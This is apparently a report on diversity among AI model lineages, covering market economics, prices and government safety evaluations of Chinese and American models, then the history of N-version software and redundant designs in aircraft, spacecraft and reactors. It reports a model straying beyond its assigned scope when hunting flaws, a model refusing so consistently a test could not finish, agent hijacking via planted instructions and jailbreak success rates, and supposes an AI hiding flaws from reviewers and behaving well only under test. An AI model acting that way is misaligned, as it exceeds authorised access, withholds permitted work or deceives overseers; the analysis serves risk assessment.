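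Let α be the share of examples for which a company teaches the most useful answer, and let L measure how far useful and safe answers differ. With unlimited data, the model's safety shortfall is α²L and its performance shortfall is (1 − α)²L. If the company's reputation can survive a safety shortfall of at most τ, then α can be no higher than √(τ/L). The remaining performance shortfall is

(√L − √τ)².

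More data cannot remove it, because the company is deliberately training its model towards a different target.

A newcomer with no safety standard to meet can teach only useful answers. Its sole disadvantage is a lack of data, and its performance shortfall shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν) as its number of examples, N, grows. It catches up when the two shortfalls are equal, so the amount of data it needs is proportional to

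(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν).

The newcomer needs only a finite amount of data to catch up, even if the established company has unlimited data. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from earlier research on language models. At that value, if scrutiny forces the established company to raise its share of safe answers from 10% to 20%, its performance shortfall quadruples, and the newcomer needs only about one fifty-ninth as much data to catch up as it did before the increase.

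If the established company has limited data, the amount a newcomer needs depends on how much the company has. When the company has relatively little, the newcomer needs about the same amount. Beyond a certain point, a tenfold increase in the company's data raises the newcomer's requirement only 5.6-fold, and eventually further increases do not raise it at all.

The newcomer's advantage shrinks if it also has to meet a safety standard. Each company's standard limits the best performance it can reach. If the established company again has unlimited data, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data each time the gap between these limits halves, rising to 15 times or more as the gap narrows further. The advantage disappears if both companies face the same standard.

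Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that scrutinising dominant companies more closely can encourage new companies to enter the market, but can also lead to a race to the bottom on safety. A government that wants more lineages for protection therefore faces a trade-off, because the lenient rules that would help a newcomer enter would also make the newcomer's models less safe.

Some evidence supports the assumption that caution makes a model less useful to some customers. The safety organisation SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. A security company with a legitimate reason to attack its own systems might therefore find GLM-5.2 more useful, even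 though Claude was more capable.

But safety and usefulness do not always conflict. A bank, for example, wants a model that resists hidden instructions as part of good performance. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers market entry rather than long-term survival, assumes that all users want the same thing, and leaves out companies that build services on someone else's AI model. It also leaves out prices, although in 2026 most followers competed by charging less, not by overtaking the leaders.

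### Prices per token and prices per task

American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a congressional report discussed in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports a smaller gap, putting the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of the leading American models it rivalled.

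List prices are also hard to compare. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input stored from an earlier request | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

A job with a million tokens of new input and 100,000 tokens of output costs $2.09 with DeepSeek and $1.20 with GPT-5.4 mini. If 90% of the input is cached, DeepSeek is cheaper, at $0.54 compared with $0.59. Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same task. On tasks that both models solved, CAISI found that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

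Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 trial in which the Israeli firm A Security used several models to look for planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, more than any other model, at $0.81 per flaw. The closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per flaw. The firm was testing its own product, and the trial left out part of the cost and included no Anthropic model. Even so, DeepSeek's result shows that a model with half the leader's Intelligence Index score can be the best buy for one job.

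But DeepSeek's model strayed outside its assignment on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the others. A company that ran it on its own network might find it probing systems nobody had agreed to test. A buyer who looked only at the price and the share of flaws found would miss this.

### What CAISI found

In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, then evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025). The following summer, it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Many of the security tests involve agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attacker planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a website.

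| Models and publication date | Capability | Security and other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey a hijacker, and answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Solved 56% of one set of software problems, against 67% for Claude Opus 4 | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
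| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind; scored 44% on a private software test, against 78% for GPT-5.5 | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About six months behind; scored 42% on the same private test | No public hijacking attack succeeded, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building software attacks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

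CAISI is not neutral. Part of its job is to assess foreign competition, and the US commerce secretary presented the 2025 results as proof that American AI dominates. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, including DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. SaferAI and the British institute found similarly weak safeguards, so CAISI is not the only source for the general finding.

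A deployer who had read only the 2025 report might have rejected GLM-5.2 as easy to hijack. That would have been mostly wrong, because hijacking results had improved by then, although the closed American models still withstood more of CAISI's custom attacks. Test results go out of date with each release, so deployers have to keep checking all ten developers' models.

Developers' own figures are a poor substitute for independent evaluations. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking came out 22 and 36 days after the models' releases, so early adopters had to choose without them.

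Models behind the frontier seem to be catching up, at least in hacking. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, and that GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind. A US government estimate put its successor, GLM-5.3, about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A shorter lag makes these models more useful as backups, but it also makes weak safeguards more dangerous.

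### Models released without safety results

When leading American developers release a major model, they often publish a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Chinese developers rarely publish anything comparable. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

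Many of the 857 models were probably too weak to need tests for dangerous abilities, so these figures overstate the problem in that respect. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so we cannot use the figures to measure the difference between Chinese and American developers. But it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

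Developers may test models and keep the results private. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. A buyer cannot tell a model with secret test results from one with none, so each deployer has to repeat work that the developer may already have done. If 100 deployers each spent $20,000 testing each of six models, they would spend $12 million. Running the same tests once and publishing the results would cost $120,000, though each deployer would still need to check its own use.

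Some followers have become more careful. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The three companies did so as the Chinese government was preparing to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. This suggests regulation can make followers more careful even where customers do not demand more care.

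### How widely companies use cheaper models

In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to the whole market because the company has an interest in the idea that companies need many models, and its customers already like to shop around. The share of tokens also overstates open-weight models' share of spending. If each open-weight token cost a thirtieth as much as a closed one, 60% of tokens would account for about 5% of spending.

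However, OpenRouter's data excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each, but neither company has paid the models' developers.

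The most capable model is not always the most widely adopted. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025, but it had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month. Familiarity and publicity probably matter too.

### Why deployers accept the weaknesses

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told congressional investigators that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said it had too little freedom to adapt closed models. Safety is not among the criteria Uren lists, though none of this suggests that the companies were looking for a less safe model.

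A model's weaknesses hardly matter for some tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but it scored far below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private software test. That weakness may matter a lot to a deployer who needs a large program rewritten, but little to one who needs summaries of phone calls. Similarly, an English-language service would rarely encounter the political bias that CAISI found mostly in Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese answers.

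An assistant that reads messages from the public is a harder case, because any guest could try to hijack it. The potential harm depends on whether the assistant can only draft replies or can also issue refunds and open other people's bookings.

Other deployers know the risks and guard against them. DoorDash told investigators that it treats everything a model reads, writes or proposes as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the files, and uses several overlapping guardrails. These protections work for any model, so the company can build them once instead of relying entirely on tests of all 25 families. A smaller deployer may not have the staff to do this.

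Some deployers may not know which lineage they are using. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A customer who used both Composer 2 and a Kimi model for diversity would still have been relying on a single lineage.

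Deployers also have little reason to care about weaknesses that harm only outsiders. A company that uses a model to summarise calls loses nothing if the same model helps a criminal plan an attack. Switching models would not protect the victims either, because the criminal can download the weights without the company's help. Weak refusals are therefore mainly a problem with how developers release models, unlike weak resistance to hijacking, which is a problem with how deployers choose them.

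The evidence partly fits all three explanations, but it comes from three large companies under investigation by Congress. They are not a representative sample, and they had good reason to describe their precautions favourably.

Some poor choices also have nothing to do with the number of lineages. A deployer who wants to save money can choose a weaker model from the same developer, and GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's overall assessment. The effect of an extra lineage depends on what its customers would otherwise have used. Suppose models from a leader, a newcomer and a cheap follower make serious mistakes in 1, 2 and 10 of every 10,000 requests. If the newcomer takes 50,000 requests from each of the others, it causes five extra mistakes among the leader's former customers and prevents 40 among the follower's. If it wins customers only from the leader, it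 only increases the number of serious mistakes.

### Lower prices, cover and bargaining power

The most obvious benefit of competition for deployers is lower prices, which can let a company afford work it would otherwise skip, such as summarising every support call.

A deployer with a second supplier can switch to it when the first is unavailable. If each supplier is out of service 0.5% of the time, a deployer with one supplier loses about 44 hours a year, while a deployer with two loses about 13 minutes if their outages are independent. In practice the gain is smaller, because suppliers may share data centres and because switching takes preparation. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had embedded in a larger system.

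Political decisions can also remove a supplier. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from the systems of US federal civilian agencies, and that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Draft Chinese export rules could restrict the use of China's best models abroad. A company that has already downloaded the weights can keep running the model if the law allows, but may get no further improvements or fixes.

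Finally, a deployer with a good alternative can bargain over safety. It could refuse to sign until a developer provides test results, promises prompt notice of security incidents or allows an outside evaluator to examine the model. If there were only one supplier, that supplier would have little reason to agree. But buyers can use the same leverage to demand fewer refusals or a lower price, and judging by what the three companies told Congress, they are likely to put price and flexibility first. Governments, which are also large customers, could insist on published safety results before they buy.

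## How much protection diverse software versions have given

A deployer who has one model check another uses an idea that software engineers have studied since the 1970s. In N-version programming, N teams independently write programs to the same specification. All the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter picks the output that most agree on. A mistake in one program does no harm if the others handle that input correctly.

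If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million, so a majority vote among them is more than 300 times as reliable as a single program. The largest experiments of the 1980s found gains of roughly 15 to 30 times, because programs written separately still fail on some of the same inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

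Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students to write software for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, completed programs. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. They also rewrote the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, so that it would not cause shared mistakes.

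Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases. They compared each program's 241 results for each case with those of a trusted program that had itself been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its results was wrong.

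Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about seven cases in 10,000, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, whereas the published statistics imply about 126 such cases if failures were independent. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 cases, and eight failed on two. Chance could not plausibly explain the excess, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

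Programmers who worked far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Professional experience did not prevent shared faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

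Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight cases.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, argued along with three former students that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, not the method. They thought the programs were too small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the teams found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

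Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their results. They said their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The six-program experiment had published no failure rates, so it could not show whether its programs failed independently. Counting identical faults was not enough to show this, because different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

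Knight and Leveson also thought that the UCLA specification had left little room for diversity. It was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, whereas theirs stated only what the program had to compute. The strongest support for their result came from a NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. A team under NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, tested these programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

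The reply compares how often single programs and groups of three failed:

| Experiment | Programs | Test cases | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, three programs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% | 15 to 20 times |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% | About 30 times |
| Kelly, at UCLA | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% | About 1.4 times |

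If the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been independent, groups of three would have failed on about one case in a million, but they failed on about 40 in a million. Kelly's small gain has another explanation, which is that voting helps little when the individual programs are often wrong. If three programs each fail 27% of the time, a vote among them would be wrong 18% of the time even if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson add that Kelly may have chosen unusually difficult test cases.

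The critics argued that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors, and that otherwise the voter at least detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. The critics are partly right, but how much their point matters depends on whether the system can stop safely. A railway signal can turn red when two programs disagree, but an aircraft in flight still needs a pilot or a program to control it.

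Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment they knew of. But the results varied widely, and some three-version systems from Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why separate teams fail together

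*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers work in complete isolation. Of all the programs that teams might write for a job, let θ(x) be the share that would fail on input x. The more difficult the input, the higher θ(x) is.

Now suppose that two teams each write a program separately. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and knowing that one failed reveals nothing new about the other. Both therefore fail with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is E[θ²]. The variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

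E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]², since E[θ] is the failure rate of one program. Var(θ) is the additional risk, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.0001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.1. One program then fails on

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011,

or about 1.1 inputs in 1,000. Both programs fail on

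0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001,

or one input in 10,000. The second program therefore cuts the failure rate 11-fold, where independence would have promised about 900-fold. Nearly all of the lost protection comes from the hard inputs. When one program fails, there is a 91% chance that the input was a hard one, and on hard inputs the other program also fails one time in ten.

These figures assume that either program can prevent the harm by itself, as when two safety systems can each shut down a reactor. A majority vote among three programs helps less, because at least two of them fail on about 2.8 inputs in 10,000, only a fourfold improvement on one program. For AI, this favours letting any lineage raise an alarm over requiring most lineages to agree, though it will produce more false alarms.

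Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Having five programs vote reduces failures about 100-fold, but if the programs failed independently, the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would build five programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion, but would need 17.

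Voting can increase the chance of failure on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of possible programs fail on an input, one program has a 60% chance of failing on it, but a majority vote among three has a 65% chance. The chance approaches 100% as more programs are added. A vote among AI models would have the same problem if most of them had learned the same mistaken belief from the same public text.

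### Choosing methods that find different inputs hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same pool of possibilities. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

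E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if each tends to do best on the inputs where the other does worst. A negative covariance makes the pair less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

In the example above, each method had hard inputs that made up 1% of the total. The table keeps each program's failure rate at 1.1 in 1,000 and varies how many of those hard inputs the methods have in common:

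| Hard inputs in common | Both programs fail on | Gain over one program |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 input in 10,000 | 11-fold |
| Half | 1 input in 20,000 | 22-fold |
| A tenth | 1 input in 98,000 | 108-fold |
| None | 1 input in 4.8 million | 5,200-fold |

Halving the overlap only doubles the protection, and even with an overlap of a tenth, the pair falls far short of the 900-fold gain that independence would give. The largest gains come from removing the last few hard inputs that both methods share, which is probably also the most difficult part.

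A different method can still be a bad choice if it is much less reliable. Suppose programs using method B fail on half of the inputs that are hard for B and on 15% of those that are hard for A. A pair with one program of each kind would then fail together on about 1.5 inputs in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 for two programs using method A. A weak AI lineage could be a poor backup for the same reason, however unusual its design.

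Littlewood and colleagues warn that developers seldom know in advance which inputs will be difficult for each method. They also report that when Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods from real programs, it was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative only in a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Diverse versions could therefore, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but nobody planning a real system should count on it.

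### Several average versions or one good one

Money for a second or third version could instead fund better work on the first. In *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version*, Hatton (1997) compared these options by reanalysing Knight and Leveson's data. Hatton concluded that several versions running in parallel are significantly more reliable than the best single version that the methods of the time could produce, and that they are cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

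Whether a single program or a vote among three is the better choice depends on how easily a developer can recognise a good program. Eight of the 27 programs failed less often than the average group of three, so a developer who could pick one of those eight would not have needed a vote. But the acceptance tests could not identify them. A program with the average failure rate had an 87% chance of passing 200 random cases, and even the worst program had a 14% chance. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against a single version that turns out unusually bad.

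Improving a single version also becomes more expensive over time, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults discovered were so rare that each would have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing one such fault hardly improves reliability. A second version can protect against many rare faults at once if it does not share them.

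But Hatton's conclusion rests heavily on one small program written by students, and on comparisons between averages. Later studies used much larger collections. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) applied the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller to 36,123 programs written to the same specification. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems, which people around the world had submitted to the programming site Online Judge. With thousands of programs for one problem, researchers can estimate how difficult each input is by counting how many programs fail on it. Competition entries are still a poor stand-in for safety-critical software, because entrants can submit a wrong answer with little penalty and try again.

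It is also hard to prove that a particular pair of programs is highly reliable. Under the method Littlewood and colleagues describe, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and showing one in a million takes about 4.6 million. Multiplying two failure rates of one in 1,000 would give one in a million without all that testing, but only if the two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the reliability life-critical systems require.

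### From software versions to AI lineages

Language models have made N-version programming cheaper. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with using them to write many versions of a program. If one model writes all the versions, they resemble Eckhardt and Lee's programs from a single pool, so adding more may give little extra protection. Versions from different lineages are closer to Littlewood and Miller's case, but only if different problems are hard for different lineages.

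The difficulty model also applies to AI lineages, since some questions are hard for every current AI model. AI developers also share text and research, which makes independent failures even less likely. A roughly tenfold gain from a second lineage could still be valuable, but the 1980s figures do not show that AI would achieve it.

The experiments depended on a common specification, which AI models mostly lack. Each radar case had one correct set of results, so a computer could find every failure by comparing outputs. Two models asked for a business plan can give different good answers or similar bad ones. Comparison works better for narrower tasks, such as finding a known type of flaw in a program or checking a sum. But the lack of a common specification also has an advantage, because an error in a shared one can mislead every team. AI developers write their own rules for how their models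 should behave, so a bad rule at one company need not affect the others.

Most deployers also don't have several models vote on each action. In a voting system, a faulty program cannot launch an interceptor if the others outvote it. An AI agent with access to a company's email can send a harmful message before any other model checks it. If half of all companies use one lineage and half use another, a fault in one reaches only half of them, but the other lineage does not prevent the damage in that half. To get the kind of protection that Knight and Leveson measured, deployers would have to run both models on the same work and compare their outputs before taking any action. Even then, the comparison would not prevent harms for which one failure is enough, such as theft.

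The largest difference is that the difficulty model assumes nobody chooses inputs to cause failures. This is reasonable for radar echoes, but an attacker will look for inputs that defeat an AI system. In the example, two programs with the same hard inputs both fail on one input in 10,000 overall. If an attacker can always supply a hard input, both programs fail one time in 100. If the programs have no hard inputs in common, an attacker who knows one program's weaknesses defeats both only one time in 100,000. Real differences between lineages therefore protect even more against an attacker than against accidents, while having more lineages helps less if they share a weakness.

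An AI system pursuing an aim of its own might deliberately write code with a hidden flaw that reviewers from other lineages are likely to miss. It might also behave well whenever it recognised a test, in which case even a million test cases could miss the failures that matter. The students' programs could do neither, so the gains in these experiments are better evidence about accidental errors than about deliberate deception.

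## What aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants paid for diverse designs

Unlike the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, whose programs never controlled a real weapon, the engineers who built airliners, the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors had to decide whether diverse designs were worth paying for when lives depended on the result. They mostly limited diversity to a small, critical part of the system and gave the backup a simpler job than the main design. A second version of a program adds about 75% to its cost, by one published estimate, and can also cause failures of its own.

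### Two types of computer on the Airbus A320

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces that steer the plane. If every computer has the same design mistake, the pilot could lose nearly all control at once. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains how Airbus guarded against this on the A320, which entered service in 1988.

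The A320 has five main flight-control computers of two types. Thomson-CSF built two, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the other three with a different processor and functional specification. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, and each channel runs its own software. Airbus therefore paid for four software packages when one could have been enough.

If the two channels' outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Using different software in the channels makes it less likely that a mistake will move a control surface the wrong way unnoticed, and using different types of computer makes it less likely that one mistake will shut down all five. The aircraft can fly safely on any one computer, and the pilots also have a mechanical backup for the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser.

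In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris report two flights on which having different computers helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both Thomson-CSF computers stopped in the heat, because their batch contained a component that did not meet the required temperature range. On an A340, a hardware fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In each case the aircraft still had computers of the other type. By then, Airbus's fly-by-wire fleet had flown more than 40 million hours.

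Identical backups can fail in this situation. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp report that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its backup guidance unit and then its active one, which had the same hardware and software, shut down for the same reason. But both Airbus cases began with hardware problems, so they are weak evidence for the value of writing the software separately.

### One program on three processors in the Boeing 777

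The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers from GEC-Marconi, each with about 132,000 lines of code, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995). FlightGlobal reports that each computer contains three different sets of microprocessors, which all perform the same calculations.

The nine processors run versions of the same program. Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalled in an online discussion that Boeing's supplier put one source code through three compilers, which translate code into processor instructions. This protects the aircraft against a faulty chip or compiler, but a mistake in the source code would affect all nine processors.

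Boeing considered having separate teams write their own programs, but its engineers later said the teams asked Boeing so many questions about the requirements that they lost much of their independence. If Boeing misunderstood a requirement, its answers would pass the misunderstanding to every team. Boeing therefore decided to concentrate on a single program. Garlington also thought, from experience and from Knight and Leveson's results, that diverse code achieved little.

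The cost of writing the code was probably not decisive. The flight-control program made up about 5% of the more than 2.6 million lines of code in the 777's avionics and entertainment system. Two more versions would have added only about 10% to that total, although flight-critical code costs more per line than most. Boeing also spent $370 million on a laboratory to test all the aircraft's systems together, which it would have needed anyway.

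Boeing put more diversity into the backups. If all three flight computers fail, simpler analogue electronics can still turn the pilot's movements into commands. If those fail too, a mechanical link controls the stabiliser trim and two of the wing panels. These backups do much less than the main computers, but they do not depend on the main program being correct.

### A second contractor for the Space Shuttle

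NASA originally planned to run the same flight software on four of the Shuttle's computers and to use a fifth for less critical work. The four could outvote a computer that broke down, but a mistake in their shared software could affect all four. A review panel concluded that flying the first test flights without a backup flight-control program would be an unnecessary risk. The panel was worried about the complicated synchronization between the computers and the lack of direct manual control.

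IBM wrote the main software, and Rockwell wrote a smaller backup program for the fifth computer. The former astronaut Mike Mullane recalls in Amazing Stories that the commander or pilot could switch to the backup by pressing a button on the control stick. The two programs ran on the same model of computer, so a hardware design fault could have affected both.

The backup delayed the Shuttle's first launch. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, reports that the crew and technicians could not start it on 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch. To be ready to take over, the backup had to follow the main computers' requests for data. A timing mistake in the main software sent some of those requests one cycle too early, so the backup treated the data as unreliable and ignored it.

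The mistake had a 1-in-67 chance of appearing each time the main computers started up. A team that tested 50 start-ups would have had a 47% chance of missing it. According to Garman's later account, *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, the launch slipped by two days, and engineers didn't fully understand the mistake until after the flight.

The fault was in the main software, but it stopped the launch because a separately written backup program had to stay synchronized with it. NASA paid for the backup and for keeping it compatible with the main software for 30 years, but no crew had to switch to it in flight during the Shuttle's 135 missions. The backup may still have been worth buying as insurance, because a single software failure during launch could have killed the crew.

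### A second protection system without computers

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down and starts its cooling when something goes wrong. For Sizewell B, a British reactor, the designers planned a computer-based primary system for all faults and a secondary system without computers for the more likely ones, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989). Each system has four channels and acts when at least two of them signal that action is needed.

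The secondary system can cover fewer faults because rare faults need less protection. Suppose each type of fault may cause an accident at most once in 10 million years. If a fault occurs once a year, the protection may fail at most once in every 10 million times it is needed, which nobody could demonstrate for one computer program. Two systems that fail once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times would together meet this target if they failed independently. If a fault occurs only once in 10,000 years, one system that fails once in 1,000 times is enough.

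Independent failure is also more plausible here than with two programs, because a system without software cannot contain a software mistake. Both systems could still fail if the designers misjudged what the reactor needs in an emergency.

Even with a secondary system, the operator still had to show that the primary one was sound. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to using the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate's successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has taken a similar approach to a more recent design. It accepted a hardware-based secondary system as diverse enough, but still required the designers to address significant shortfalls it found in the main computer platform.

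Designers can also add diversity late. According to ONR, British regulators formally questioned the control architecture, including its diversity, of the EPR, a French reactor design. The designers later added a non-computerised safety system, according to the revision history in EDF Energy's safety report.

*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, considers how much diversity is enough once an assessment has shown that a plant needs some. It groups designs by how far their technology differs. The widest difference is between analogue and digital equipment, the next is between ordinary processors and chips configured for one task, and the narrowest is between two brands of ordinary processor. AI lineages that all train similar neural networks on similar chips would be closest to the narrowest group,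 even if they came from different companies.

### Why a second version costs less than the first

The Shape of Code puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at around N times the cost of one. In 1990, the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues calculated lower costs, at about 1.75 times that of a single program for two versions and about 2.25 times (with a range of 1.78 to 2.71) for three versions with a vote.

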